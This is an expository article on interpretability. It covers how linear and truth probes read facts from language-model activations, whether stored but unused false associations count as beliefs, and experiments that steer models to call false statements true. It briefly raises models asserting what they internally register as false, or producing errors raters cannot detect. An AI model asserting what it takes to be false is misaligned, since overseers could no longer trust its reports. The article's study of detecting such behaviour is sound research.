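# Inert false associations in language models and what belief probes read

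## What a probe reads and what an inert false association is

A large language model is a neural network that computes long lists of numbers to produce text. Researchers can read information out of those numbers, such as which country a city lies in or whether a sentence is true. Some hope to use this information to find out what a model believes, and in particular to catch a model that asserts something it believes to be false. But a model can contain information that never affects its output, and if some of that information is wrong, a researcher may find a falsehood inside a model that always answers correctly. An inert false association is a falsehood of this kind that links an entity (a person, place or company) to an attribute the entity does not have. The link can be read from the model's internals but has no effect on its answers.

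Whether such a link counts as a false belief depends on what a belief is, and researchers disagree about that.

### How a model recalls a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer.

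Each layer has two parts. An attention block moves information between tokens, by letting the vector at one position take in content from earlier positions. A feed-forward block, often called an MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying and altering model internals, write the update as a sum:

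activation at the next layer = activation at this layer + attention output + feed-forward output

The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so whatever one layer writes stays there, used or not, unless a later layer cancels it. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) uses this to explain why a feature can remain readable when no later layer uses it, and reports one attribute that was easiest to read at a layer where changing it had almost no effect.

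When a language model recalls a fact, it regularly produces other information that it doesn't use. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. At every layer, they used the model's own output step to turn the activation on the last token of the entity's name into a ranking of the vocabulary, then counted how many of the top 50 tokens also occurred in Wikipedia passages about the entity. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For Joe Montana, an American football quarterback, GPT-J's top tokens included "football", "NFL", "quarterback", "retired" and "Award". Early feed-forward blocks add most of this information.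 When Geva and colleagues zeroed the output of ten consecutive blocks of this kind in GPT-2, the share fell by about 88%.

Up to this point, the model has collected the entity's attributes regardless of which one the answer requires. Attention in the later layers selects the required attribute and carries it from the entity's name to the final token, where the model forms its answer. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, Geva and colleagues found at least one layer where the attention block's contribution to the final token had the eventual answer as its top-ranked word. In the entity's own activation, the same answer had an average rank of 999.5 out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. Attention therefore promotes the answer over many other candidates, and most of the attributes the model collected go unused on any one question.

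GPT-2's top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, suggest how a wrong attribute could end up in an activation alongside correct ones. They included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". This is only a hint, because a high rank does not establish any particular relation between the entity and the token, and overlap with Wikipedia measures relatedness rather than truth.

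The parts of the network that do the gathering vary between models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on 17 models. They confirmed the role of early feed-forward blocks in the GPT family, but found that the earliest attention blocks contributed more in models based on Qwen.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical account of the broader pattern of gathering and then selecting. It proves that a one-layer transformer can store R attributes for each of N entities by giving every entity a vector that combines the vectors of all its attributes. A small feed-forward block then extracts the attribute named in the question. The number of dimensions needs to grow only in proportion to R log N, and this efficiency is a reason to expect training to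 find the arrangement. One-layer models trained on random facts about 4,096 entities did learn it. When Ravfogel and colleagues altered an entity's vector to swap a single attribute, the model's answer to the matching question changed accordingly, while its answers to other questions stayed largely the same. In models whose vectors had too few dimensions to hold everything, 78–84% of the errors were attributes of the right entity that belonged to a different question.

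They could also read attributes from the activation on an entity's name in five ordinary pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. Unlike the experiments on small models, this establishes only that the attributes are readable, not that a selector picks among them.

### Linear probes

The usual tool for reading an activation is a linear probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property. The language model itself stays fixed. The researcher runs it on a set of inputs with known labels, records the activations, and looks for a vector of weights w and a number b such that

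score = w·h + b

comes out positive for one label and negative for the other. Here h is the activation, and w·h means: multiply each entry of w by the matching entry of h, then add up the results. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it. If the probe works on inputs that were not in its training data, the property is decodable.

There are two common ways to find w. Logistic regression turns the score z into a probability with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and adjusts w and b to make the training labels as probable as possible. The difference of means requires no such search, because it subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other, giving w = μ⁺ − μ⁻. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) uses logistic regression to detect hazards and a difference of means as a direction along which to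 push the model.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe a case in which truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature lies along another that is not perpendicular to it. When a straight boundary can separate the classes perfectly, logistic regression tends towards the boundary with the widest margin. This tilts w away from the truth direction, which reduces interference from the other feature. The difference of means still points along the truth direction unless the other feature varies with truth in the training data, in which case it partly reflects that feature too.

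Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that a transformer's architecture forces some information into a form that a weighted sum can recover, even though the network is deep and non-linear. Important parts of the transformer read the residual stream by taking weighted sums, so information meant for those parts has to be in that form. As a check, they trained a small transformer on modular division with a non-linear output stage in place of the usual linear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%.

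This explains why information that a model uses should be readable, but it doesn't show that the model uses all the information a probe can read. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. They recommend using successful probes to form hypotheses about what the model uses, then testing those hypotheses with other experiments.

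Two kinds of probe matter for false associations. An attribute probe predicts an attribute of an entity. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) gives as examples where a city is, when a person lived and what a character feels. A truth probe separates activations on true statements from activations on false ones along a direction called the truth direction.

A stored falsehood bears on these two in different ways. Suppose that a model's activation on the name of a certain basketball player also carries "baseball". An attribute probe for sports may read "baseball" directly, since this is exactly the sort of thing it detects. A truth probe takes its reading from a whole statement, such as "She plays basketball", and there the stray association matters only if it shifts the activation along the truth direction. Let a be the association's contribution to the activation and h everything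 else. Then

w·(h + a) + b = (w·h + b) + w·a

If a is perpendicular to w, the last term is zero, and the truth probe gives the same score as it would without the association, even if an attribute probe can read the association clearly. The association flips the truth probe's verdict only if w·a has the opposite sign to the rest of the score and a larger magnitude. So a wrong reading from an attribute probe is not by itself a reason to distrust a truth probe on the same model.

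### The definition, and why it needs a range of prompts

An inert false association is a decodable link between an entity and an attribute that the entity does not have. To count as inert, the link must have no effect on the model's outputs over a stated range of prompts.

Correct answers alone do not establish the last condition. A model might answer "basketball" every time but give that answer a lower probability than it would without "baseball" in the activation. We need to know whether the model uses the association. Information counts as used if changing it inside the model changes the output in the way we would expect from its content. If the model uses the association, replacing "baseball" with "tennis" should make "tennis" a more likely answer.

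Researchers have three main ways to make such changes. Ablation removes a component of an activation, usually by setting it to zero or to an average value. Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, Marks and Tegmark copied activations from a prompt about Toronto into a run on an otherwise identical prompt about Chicago. Steering adds a chosen direction to the residual stream. This direction is often computed from the difference between activations under contrasting conditions, as *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes.

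The definition has to specify the range of prompts because otherwise the third condition is either too easy to meet or impossible to verify. If the prompts only ask where the player was born, "baseball" has no effect, but neither does anything else the model holds about her career. Every ordinary false belief would then count as inert as long as nobody asked about it. The range must therefore include questions that ask for the attribute directly, and preferably some that depend on it indirectly, such as which league she plays in or what equipment she needs.

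Nobody can try every prompt, and an association that has no effect on a few hundred may still affect the output on others. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a study of misleading results from patching, distinguishes causally disconnected directions, along which changes cannot alter the output, from dormant directions, along which changes can alter it but the model does not ordinarily make them on the inputs under study. An association of either kind might look the same until an unusual prompt makes a dormant one affect the output. An experiment can therefore support the claim that an association is inert over a stated range of prompts, such as direct questions in English about her sport, but not that it is inert on every prompt.

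### A two-coordinate example

A simple example shows how a truth probe can go wrong on an inert false association. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the model answers "true" when coordinate 1 is positive and "false" when it is negative. Coordinate 2 holds a leftover association that has no effect on the output.

In data where both coordinates happen to agree with the label, true statements give the activation (1, 1) and false ones give (−1, −1). A truth probe trained on these data has no way to distinguish the coordinate that the model uses from the one it ignores. Logistic regression tends towards the widest-margin boundary, which splits the weight evenly, with w = (0.5, 0.5) and b = 0. The difference of means, (1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (2, 2), points the same way.

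Then comes a true statement on which the coordinates disagree, with h = (2, −3). The output depends on coordinate 1 alone, so it is +2, and the model correctly answers "true". The probe's score is

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5

which is a verdict of "false". A researcher who trusted the probe would conclude that the model was asserting something it took to be untrue.

Setting coordinate 2 to zero, so that h = (2, 0), raises the probe's score to +1, "true", but leaves the model's output at +2. A researcher who looks only at the probe's score could wrongly take the change as confirmation that the model held a false belief and that the ablation removed it.

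The fault is in the training data. If we double each class by adding true statements with activation (1, −1) and false ones with (−1, 1), the class averages become (1, 0) for true and (−1, 0) for false. Both fitting methods then produce a probe with all its weight on coordinate 1, which scores (2, −3) as true. This repair is harder in a real model because activations have many coordinates and nobody has a list of the associations that happened to correlate with truth in the training set.

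Whether an association is inert depends on the range of prompts considered. Suppose the output in the example is instead coordinate 1 plus s times coordinate 2, where s is 0 on ordinary prompts and 1 on a few rare ones. The association is as inert as before over the ordinary prompts, but on a rare prompt the output is 2 − 3 = −1, and the model answers "false".

There are three views on whether the original model, with its output of +2 and its probe score of −0.5, holds a false belief. The first is that a truth signal shows what the model believes if probes can read it reliably across many kinds of statement. The second, represented by the 2024 paper *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, is stricter and requires that the model also use the signal. The third is that readings of the model's internals can't show what it believes, either because its consistent behaviour settles that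 or because there is no belief to find.

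## The view that a readable truth signal shows what a model believes

On the first view, a model's answers are evidence of what it believes, but a reliable truth probe may be better evidence when the two disagree.

The case for this view begins with the idea that training on text prediction should favour models that register whether a statement is true, because they will better predict what follows it. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, compare two statements. After "The sun orbits the Earth", the next sentence may well explain that this is an old misconception. After "The Earth orbits the sun", it is more likely to be about the other planets.

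Training does not ensure that a model's assertions match what it takes to be true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, point out that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one trained on human ratings may produce errors the raters cannot detect. Either model could compute that a statement is false and output it anyway. If that happens, a researcher who wants to know what the model takes to be true should look at its activations.

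The case for this view is stronger when a probe succeeds on topics that were absent from its training data. The researcher supplies the labels during training, but on a new topic the probe has to classify statements from the model's activations alone. Something in the model must therefore distinguish true statements from false ones, and on this view, making that distinction is what it means for a language model to believe something.

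### The first truth probes

To test this, Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, and ran them through two models, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA-2-7b. They trained their probe, a small neural network rather than a linear classifier, on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning what true sentences on that topic look like. At the best layer, its average accuracy was 71% for OPT and 83% for LLaMA-2. When they showed OPT a few labelled examples and asked it directly whether a sentence was true, accuracy was about 54%, barely better than guessing.

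The probe was also a better guide to truth than the probability the model assigned to a sentence. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a much higher probability than "The world is round and rotates", perhaps because the first sentence is common in its training data. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), the probe scored the first sentence 0.03 and the second 0.62. The probe did less well on 245 sentences that OPT had written. Its accuracy was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, and at most 71% after Azaria and Mitchell chose a better cut-off.

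Training a probe on labels is of limited use for finding out what a model knows about questions that people cannot answer, because people cannot supply the labels. Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid labels with contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values.

For each yes-no question, they wrote a pair of texts: x⁺, which answers the question "Yes", and x⁻, which answers it "No". Exactly one of the two is right. They ran both through the model and subtracted the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, to remove the uninteresting difference between the two words. A linear probe then turned each result into a probability p that the text is true. They adjusted the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

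loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}]²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. On its own, this term would allow the probe to output 0.5 for everything. The second term, the confidence loss, prevents that by requiring one of the two probabilities to be close to zero. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 has a total loss of 0.01, while one that outputs 0.5 for both has a total loss of 0.25. A probe that outputs 0 for both has a consistency loss of 1.

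This method uses no labels. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. Average accuracy across ten datasets was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correction for a bias towards one answer. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%.

Burns and colleagues compared the accuracy of models' answers with that of a probe on their activations. They put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping the model would imitate them. Most of the models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA stayed high, at 82.1% without the misleading questions and 83.8% with them.

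### Early objections and replies

According to Marks and Tegmark, Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2023 that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated statements, and the probes of Burns and colleagues had similar problems. A probe that reads truth should classify "Paris is in France" as true and "Paris is not in France" as false. If it instead reads how closely the model associates "Paris" with "France", it will classify both sentences the same way.

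Marks and Tegmark responded by using simpler statements, larger models and training data that included statements together with their opposites, so that close association no longer predicted the label. They trained probes on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", then tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean. Every probing method they tried was more than 95% accurate in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. Comparing numbers and translating Spanish have little in common, so this is good evidence that the signal is not tied to one topic.

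They also checked whether the probes were only detecting how likely a text was. Among the negated translation statements, true ones tend to be less likely than false ones, and for the 70-billion-parameter model the correlation between truth and log probability was −0.89. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance at separating true statements from false ones on some datasets of this kind.

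Their last experiment made a model treat false statements as true. They showed it two labelled statements, then a new one followed by "This statement is:", and recorded the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". While the model processed a false statement, they added the truth direction to the activations at the end of the statement, scaled to move the average false statement to the average true one. On their measure, 0 means the addition had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones. With a difference-of-means direction from statements about cities and their negations, the effect in the 13-billion-parameter model was 0.85. Subtracting the same direction from true statements made the model treat them as false, with an effect of 0.97.

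The test statements were about Spanish words, so the direction worked outside the topic it came from. But a direction derived from likely and unlikely text also had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, so the result is less specific to truth than it might seem. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from related properties, such as being commonly believed.

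Bürger and colleagues addressed the problem of negation in 2024 by describing two directions instead of one. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) follows their set-up. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. An activation's position along the general truth direction varies with t. Its position along the polarity-dependent direction varies with t × s, which equals t for affirmative statements and −t for negated ones. If all the training statements are affirmative, s is always +1 and a probe may rely on both directions, as in the two-coordinate example. It will then misclassify negated statements whenever the polarity-dependent part outweighs the general one.

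Whether the polarity-dependent or the general direction dominates depends on the layer. At layer 7, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* attributes about 38% of the truth-related variation to the polarity-dependent direction and only about 10% to the general one. By the middle layers, the general direction dominates. Marks and Tegmark found a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B, where statements about cities and their negations first separated in opposite directions and lined up only in later layers. A probe's failure on negation is therefore a reason to distrust that probe, but not to conclude that the model lacks a general truth signal.

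In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe tracking any yes-no property of the questions can achieve as low a loss in contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised method, as one tracking truth. For example, if h is 1 for questions with an even number of words and 0 for the rest, a probe can output p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero.

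A proof that such probes exist doesn't show that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it does. They had a model classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of the prompt. On activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the unsupervised methods fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews. Contrast-consistent search often learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her opinion of each review, which the probes learned.

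*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the weakness to an unstated assumption. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, their wording, and the method then assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge. Labels avoid this problem by specifying which property to look for, at least when no other property goes along with truth in the training data. Farquhar and colleagues raise a broader worry that labels don't address. A model can represent what Alice thinks, so the opinions in its activations need not be its own, and there may be no way to tell whose opinion a probe has found.

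### The argument that models know more than they say

The main argument for this view comes from cases where a probe gets the answer right and the model gets it wrong. The correct information must then be somewhere in the activations, and it seems odd to deny that the model has it just because the output is wrong.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, looked for these cases in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models answered questions from ten datasets in free text, and linear probes predicted whether each answer was correct. The probes' accuracy depended heavily on which token they read. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the signal was strongest at the answer, "Hartford". The usual measure of such probes is AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing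 and 1 is perfect. On trivia questions, a probe at the answer token scored 0.85 for Mistral-7b-instruct, while the best of their measures based on the model's output probabilities scored 0.75.

They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose among them. This changed little where the model was already mostly right, and helped most on groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the correct answer. In one such group, the model gave the same wrong answer to each question at least half the time and the right answer at least once. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some of these groups.

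A readable truth signal shows that a model's activations differ depending on whether it is processing a right or a wrong answer, even if it usually produces the wrong one. It doesn't quite show that the right answer was present in the activations while the model was producing the wrong one. People can often recognize the right answer in a list when they couldn't have come up with it themselves.

A second finding by Orgad and colleagues poses a problem for a view that requires a truth signal to be reliable across many kinds of statement. Probes trained on one dataset and tested on another rarely did better than the model's output probabilities. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They conclude that models have several notions of truth rather than one. Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred better across topics, but they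 were tested on short statements from fixed templates rather than on a model's own answers to varied tasks.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap. It defines knowledge as how often a model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one, according to *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026). The score can come from the activations or from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) gives the main result as a relative gap of 40% in favour of the activations. For example, if token probabilities put the correct answer first in 50% of comparisons, the activations would do so in 70%. Sometimes a model ranked a correct answer above all others but failed to generate it even after many attempts.

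The same pattern appears in much stronger models, in a study that used no probes. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the preceding passage, and as known if the model correctly answered four differently worded questions about it. Two questions followed Wikipedia's order, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

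The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% when answering without reasoning first, and 11–12% with reasoning. Most obscure facts were encoded but hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and directly recalled 63.3% of those it had encoded. For the most-visited fifth, it encoded 99.5% and directly recalled 84.6% of those.

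Some of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but it counts as known only if the model succeeds on all four questions. However, in models built to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but did not directly know, and at most about 20% of those they had not encoded. This suggests that the models had in fact stored the encoded facts.

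Sok and colleagues gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them complete it. They excluded questions with one-token answers so that the cue never gave the whole answer. On the remaining questions, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. Llama-3.1 8B could also solve 77% of the errors that the cue corrected in at least one of 16 attempts at step-by-step reasoning, compared with 59% of its errors overall.

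A first token also hints at the answer, since anyone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. To control for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions that called for the same type of answer and tested each question with its own answer's first token and with its partner's. They chose pairs in which the model had assigned the two tokens about equal probability. Four models continued the correct start more confidently than the incorrect one on 60–67% of questions, compared with 50% by chance, so the correct token does slightly more than hint at the answer. Without it, the models seldom found the right start. When Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B search over 36 possible first characters, it usually chose its own wrong one.

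These findings support the claim that a model can have correct information that is missing from a given answer. They are weaker support for relying on probes, because a different prompt, some reasoning or a single token is often enough to elicit the information. Calderon and colleagues suggest that when knowledge seems accessible only through a model's internals, its recall may depend on context.

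### How much of the gap needs a probe?

The argument for probes depends on the activations containing information that is missing from the model's outputs. In 2023, Liu and colleagues traced much of the probes' advantage to better calibration, meaning that the probes' scores more closely matched the chance of being right. On that account, the probes had not found confident answers that were missing from the models' outputs.

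Villuri and colleagues have since carried out a more detailed audit. They began with the usual set-up, in which a model writes an answer, here the conclusion of a logical argument, and a probe predicts whether it is correct. For comparison, they trained a classifier on ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness. When they used keywords to grade the conclusions, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.870 on unfamiliar material and the probe had 0.856. When they used two AI judges instead, the classifier did clearly better than the probe for a 4-billion-parameter model, with 0.947 against 0.818 under the strict standard.

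The explanation is that these models tended to go wrong by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are visible in the text. A probe can pick up the same signs from the activations, in which case its success is not evidence of hidden knowledge. This does not overturn the results of Orgad and colleagues, whose questions included trivia, where a wrong answer can look just like a right one. But studies of this type need to compare probes with the visible text as well as with output probabilities.

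To remove these signs, Villuri and colleagues stopped the model from writing its own answer. They took 600 logical arguments and paired each one's true conclusion with a corrupted version that differed by a single change of meaning, such as an added negation or two swapped terms. The model read the premises and one conclusion, then answered "YES" or "NO" to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, but Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, answered "YES" to all of them, so its answers did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones.

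Next, they looked at the scores behind the answers. Before a model produces a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score. The margin is the score for "YES" minus the score for "NO". When the model has to choose between the two words, it answers "YES" whenever the margin is above zero. Measuring the margin requires access to the model's output scores, but no probe or training. If the margin tends to be higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, the output scores already distinguish the two, even when the model gives the same answer every time.

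Finally, they trained a linear probe on the activations for arguments from 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining structure, repeating this for each one. Anything the probe could detect but the margin could not might be knowledge that only the internals reveal.

For Qwen3-0.6B, the margin had an AUROC of 0.887 and the probe 0.964, so most of the supposedly hidden truth signal was in the output scores. The model answered "YES" every time because all its margins were positive, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Moving the cut-off from zero to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Giving the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect because it centred the margins around zero and largely preserved their order.

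Logic did not account for all of the probe's remaining advantage. A false conclusion can sound implausible by itself, and a probe given only the conclusions, without their premises, still reached 0.817. Villuri and colleagues therefore built a second task without such clues. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model has to judge whether it ends at a stated position. Every false position was the true endpoint of some other path with the same number of moves, so the position alone gave no clue, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500. Villuri and colleagues reported the following results on both tasks:

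| Task | Model size (parameters) | Margin (AUROC) | Probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.6 billion | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Logic | 4 billion | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Logic | 8 billion | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| Ant, 2–3 moves | 0.6 billion | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Ant, 4–6 moves | 0.6 billion | 0.538 | 0.581 |

On long paths, both methods found almost no signal. On short ones, the probe detected a signal that was only weakly present in the margin, and neither the wording of the answer nor the plausibility of the position explains it. This is the best evidence in the audit that activations can contain a truth signal that outputs lack. But it comes from one small model, and an AUROC of 0.70 is far below the reliability that the view requires. On the logic task, the probe's advantage almost disappears in the larger models.

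A misplaced cut-off may also contribute to some more dramatic reports. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave eight models 80 questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as a fictional world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe recovered the answer that the premises supported at least 96.9% of the time, but the models' own answers were right on only 35–52.5% of the questions. A model that always answered "Yes" would score 47.5%, and one that always answered "No" would score 52.5%. Both scores fall within the reported range, so accuracy alone cannot rule out that some models gave the same answer throughout, though Ding and Zhang argue against this.

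Another difficulty with treating Ding and Zhang's probe readings as beliefs is that the probe detects what follows from the premises. A model can work out that smoking prevents lung cancer in a fictional world without believing that it does in the real one.

The audit gives the view some support. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the direction that produces the margin separated valid from invalid conclusions as well as the best probe direction did. The same information therefore reaches the output, which makes it harder to dismiss the signal as an accident of probing. But this also removes much of the reason for preferring the probe to the output, and where the two agree, we can't tell which of them determines what the model believes.

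### What the view implies for an inert false association

Taken strictly, the view counts an inert false association as a belief if a reliable truth probe classifies it as true. Suppose a truth probe that has worked well on thousands of varied statements marks "She plays baseball" as true of a certain basketball player. The model answers "basketball" whenever it is asked about her sport, and it names the right league and equipment. Under this view, the model still believes that she plays baseball, because belief requires only a readable signal and a reliable probe.

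The reasoning is the same as in the argument from hidden knowledge. When a model gives a wrong answer and a probe identifies the right one, people who hold this view take the probe reading as what the model believes. They should do the same in the basketball case, where the answer is right and the probe reading is wrong, because beliefs can be false. A researcher who trusted the probe only when it agreed with the facts would be using the facts to decide what the model believes.

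A defender of the view can narrow the problem by pointing out that the view concerns only truth signals, so a stray association that only an attribute probe can read does not count as a belief. Many stray associations will be of this kind, but not necessarily all.

The defender might also say that the probe made a mistake, as any instrument sometimes does. Azaria and Mitchell's results include a likely example. Their probe correctly gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" a score of 0.99 and "Kevin Durant is a baseball player" a score of 0.0001. But it gave only 0.05 to "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", which uses a rare word for a basketball player. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that OPT was unfamiliar with the word, and do not infer that it had a false belief about Durant.

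That is surely the sensible reading, but it relies on how the model handles the word and on the scores of related sentences, not on the probe's score for that sentence. If defenders of the view let this evidence overrule the probe, they give up the claim that a readable signal is enough for belief. Otherwise, they must accept that the model believes the basketball player plays baseball, even though this belief makes no difference to anything the model says about her.

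## The view that a belief must be used by the model

On the second view, a researcher should still be able to read a belief from a model's activations, but the model must also use the belief to work out what to say. Suppose again that a probe reads "baseball" from a basketball player's name, and that removing the association changes none of the model's answers about her. On this view, the association is in the model but isn't a belief.

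The main reason for requiring that the model use a belief is that many things carry information without believing it. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, give the example of tracks in the snow. A person can learn about the local wildlife from the tracks, although the snow knows nothing about it.

The opposing view also has a long tradition. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes theories that explain representation in terms of carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. If that is all representation requires, a successful probe is good evidence that a model represents what the probe detects. The two sides disagree about whether the model must also use the information.

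### Earlier arguments for requiring use

In 1929, the philosopher Frank Ramsey described a belief as a map by which we steer. If a sailor has two charts of a bay and always steers by the same one, the other is no evidence of where she thinks the rocks are. On this view, an inert false association is likewise no evidence of what a model believes, because the model doesn't use it.

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, used the term "subdoxastic states" for psychological states that help to cause beliefs without being beliefs themselves. For example, people can usually tell whether a sentence in their own language is grammatical. Their minds presumably store information about the language's grammar, but most people cannot state the rules.

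Stich argued that beliefs differ from these states in two ways. People can normally report what they believe, and they can combine almost any belief with others to reach new conclusions. For example, someone might believe that if a certain rule of grammar holds, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken if she also believes the rule, but not if only her language-processing system contains it.

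An inert false association is even more isolated than a stored rule of grammar, which at least affects which sentences a person accepts. The model neither reports "baseball" nor reasons from it, so the association lacks both of Stich's marks of belief, and we don't have to decide which matters more. A later blog post, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, addresses that question by considering someone who would consciously judge that the rule holds but would not draw the conclusion about Chomsky.

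A similar argument comes from neuroscience. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes draw heavily on a technique in which researchers train a linear classifier on brain scans to find out what information the brain represents. In 2019, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein argued that the classifier's success doesn't show that the brain uses the information. The classifier may have access to information that the brain doesn't. Each unit of a typical scan covers 27 cubic millimetres and averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, and there is no reason to think any other part of the brain receives that average.

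A probe on a language model has better access, because it reads the same vector that the later layers receive. But it can still rely on information that the model doesn't use, as the two-coordinate example shows. The argument therefore applies to language models too, except that researchers can change the activations and observe the effect.

Ruth Millikan, another philosopher, goes further and argues that a signal's content depends on what uses, or consumes, the signal. Other bees use a honeybee's dance to find nectar. The dance represents the nectar's location because the other bees can use the dance successfully only if there is nectar there.

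Stich and Millikan therefore give different accounts of what the probe has found when it reads "baseball". For Stich, a state represents something if its causes or effects resemble those of the corresponding belief. An association with no effects can still have the right sort of cause, such as training text that links the player with baseball. It can then falsely represent her as playing baseball, though the model doesn't believe she does. For Millikan, a kind of state that nothing uses has no content. The probe has then found a pattern from which a researcher can predict the word "baseball", but the model contains no falsehood about the player.

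On Millikan's view, whether an unused state has content depends on what counts as the same kind of state. A bee dance that no bee watches still has a meaning, because bees normally use such dances. Similarly, if a model's later layers normally read a player's sport from a particular direction, "baseball" along that direction might have content even if the model doesn't use it for this player.

### Four criteria for a belief-like state

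In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose criteria for when a representation in a language model counts as a belief. Decision theorists usually infer people's beliefs from their choices. Someone who would rather get a dollar if it rains than if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. This is hard to do with a language model, because nobody can pay it and it may have no preferences. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs in the model's activations, but they still expect those beliefs to guide what the model does.

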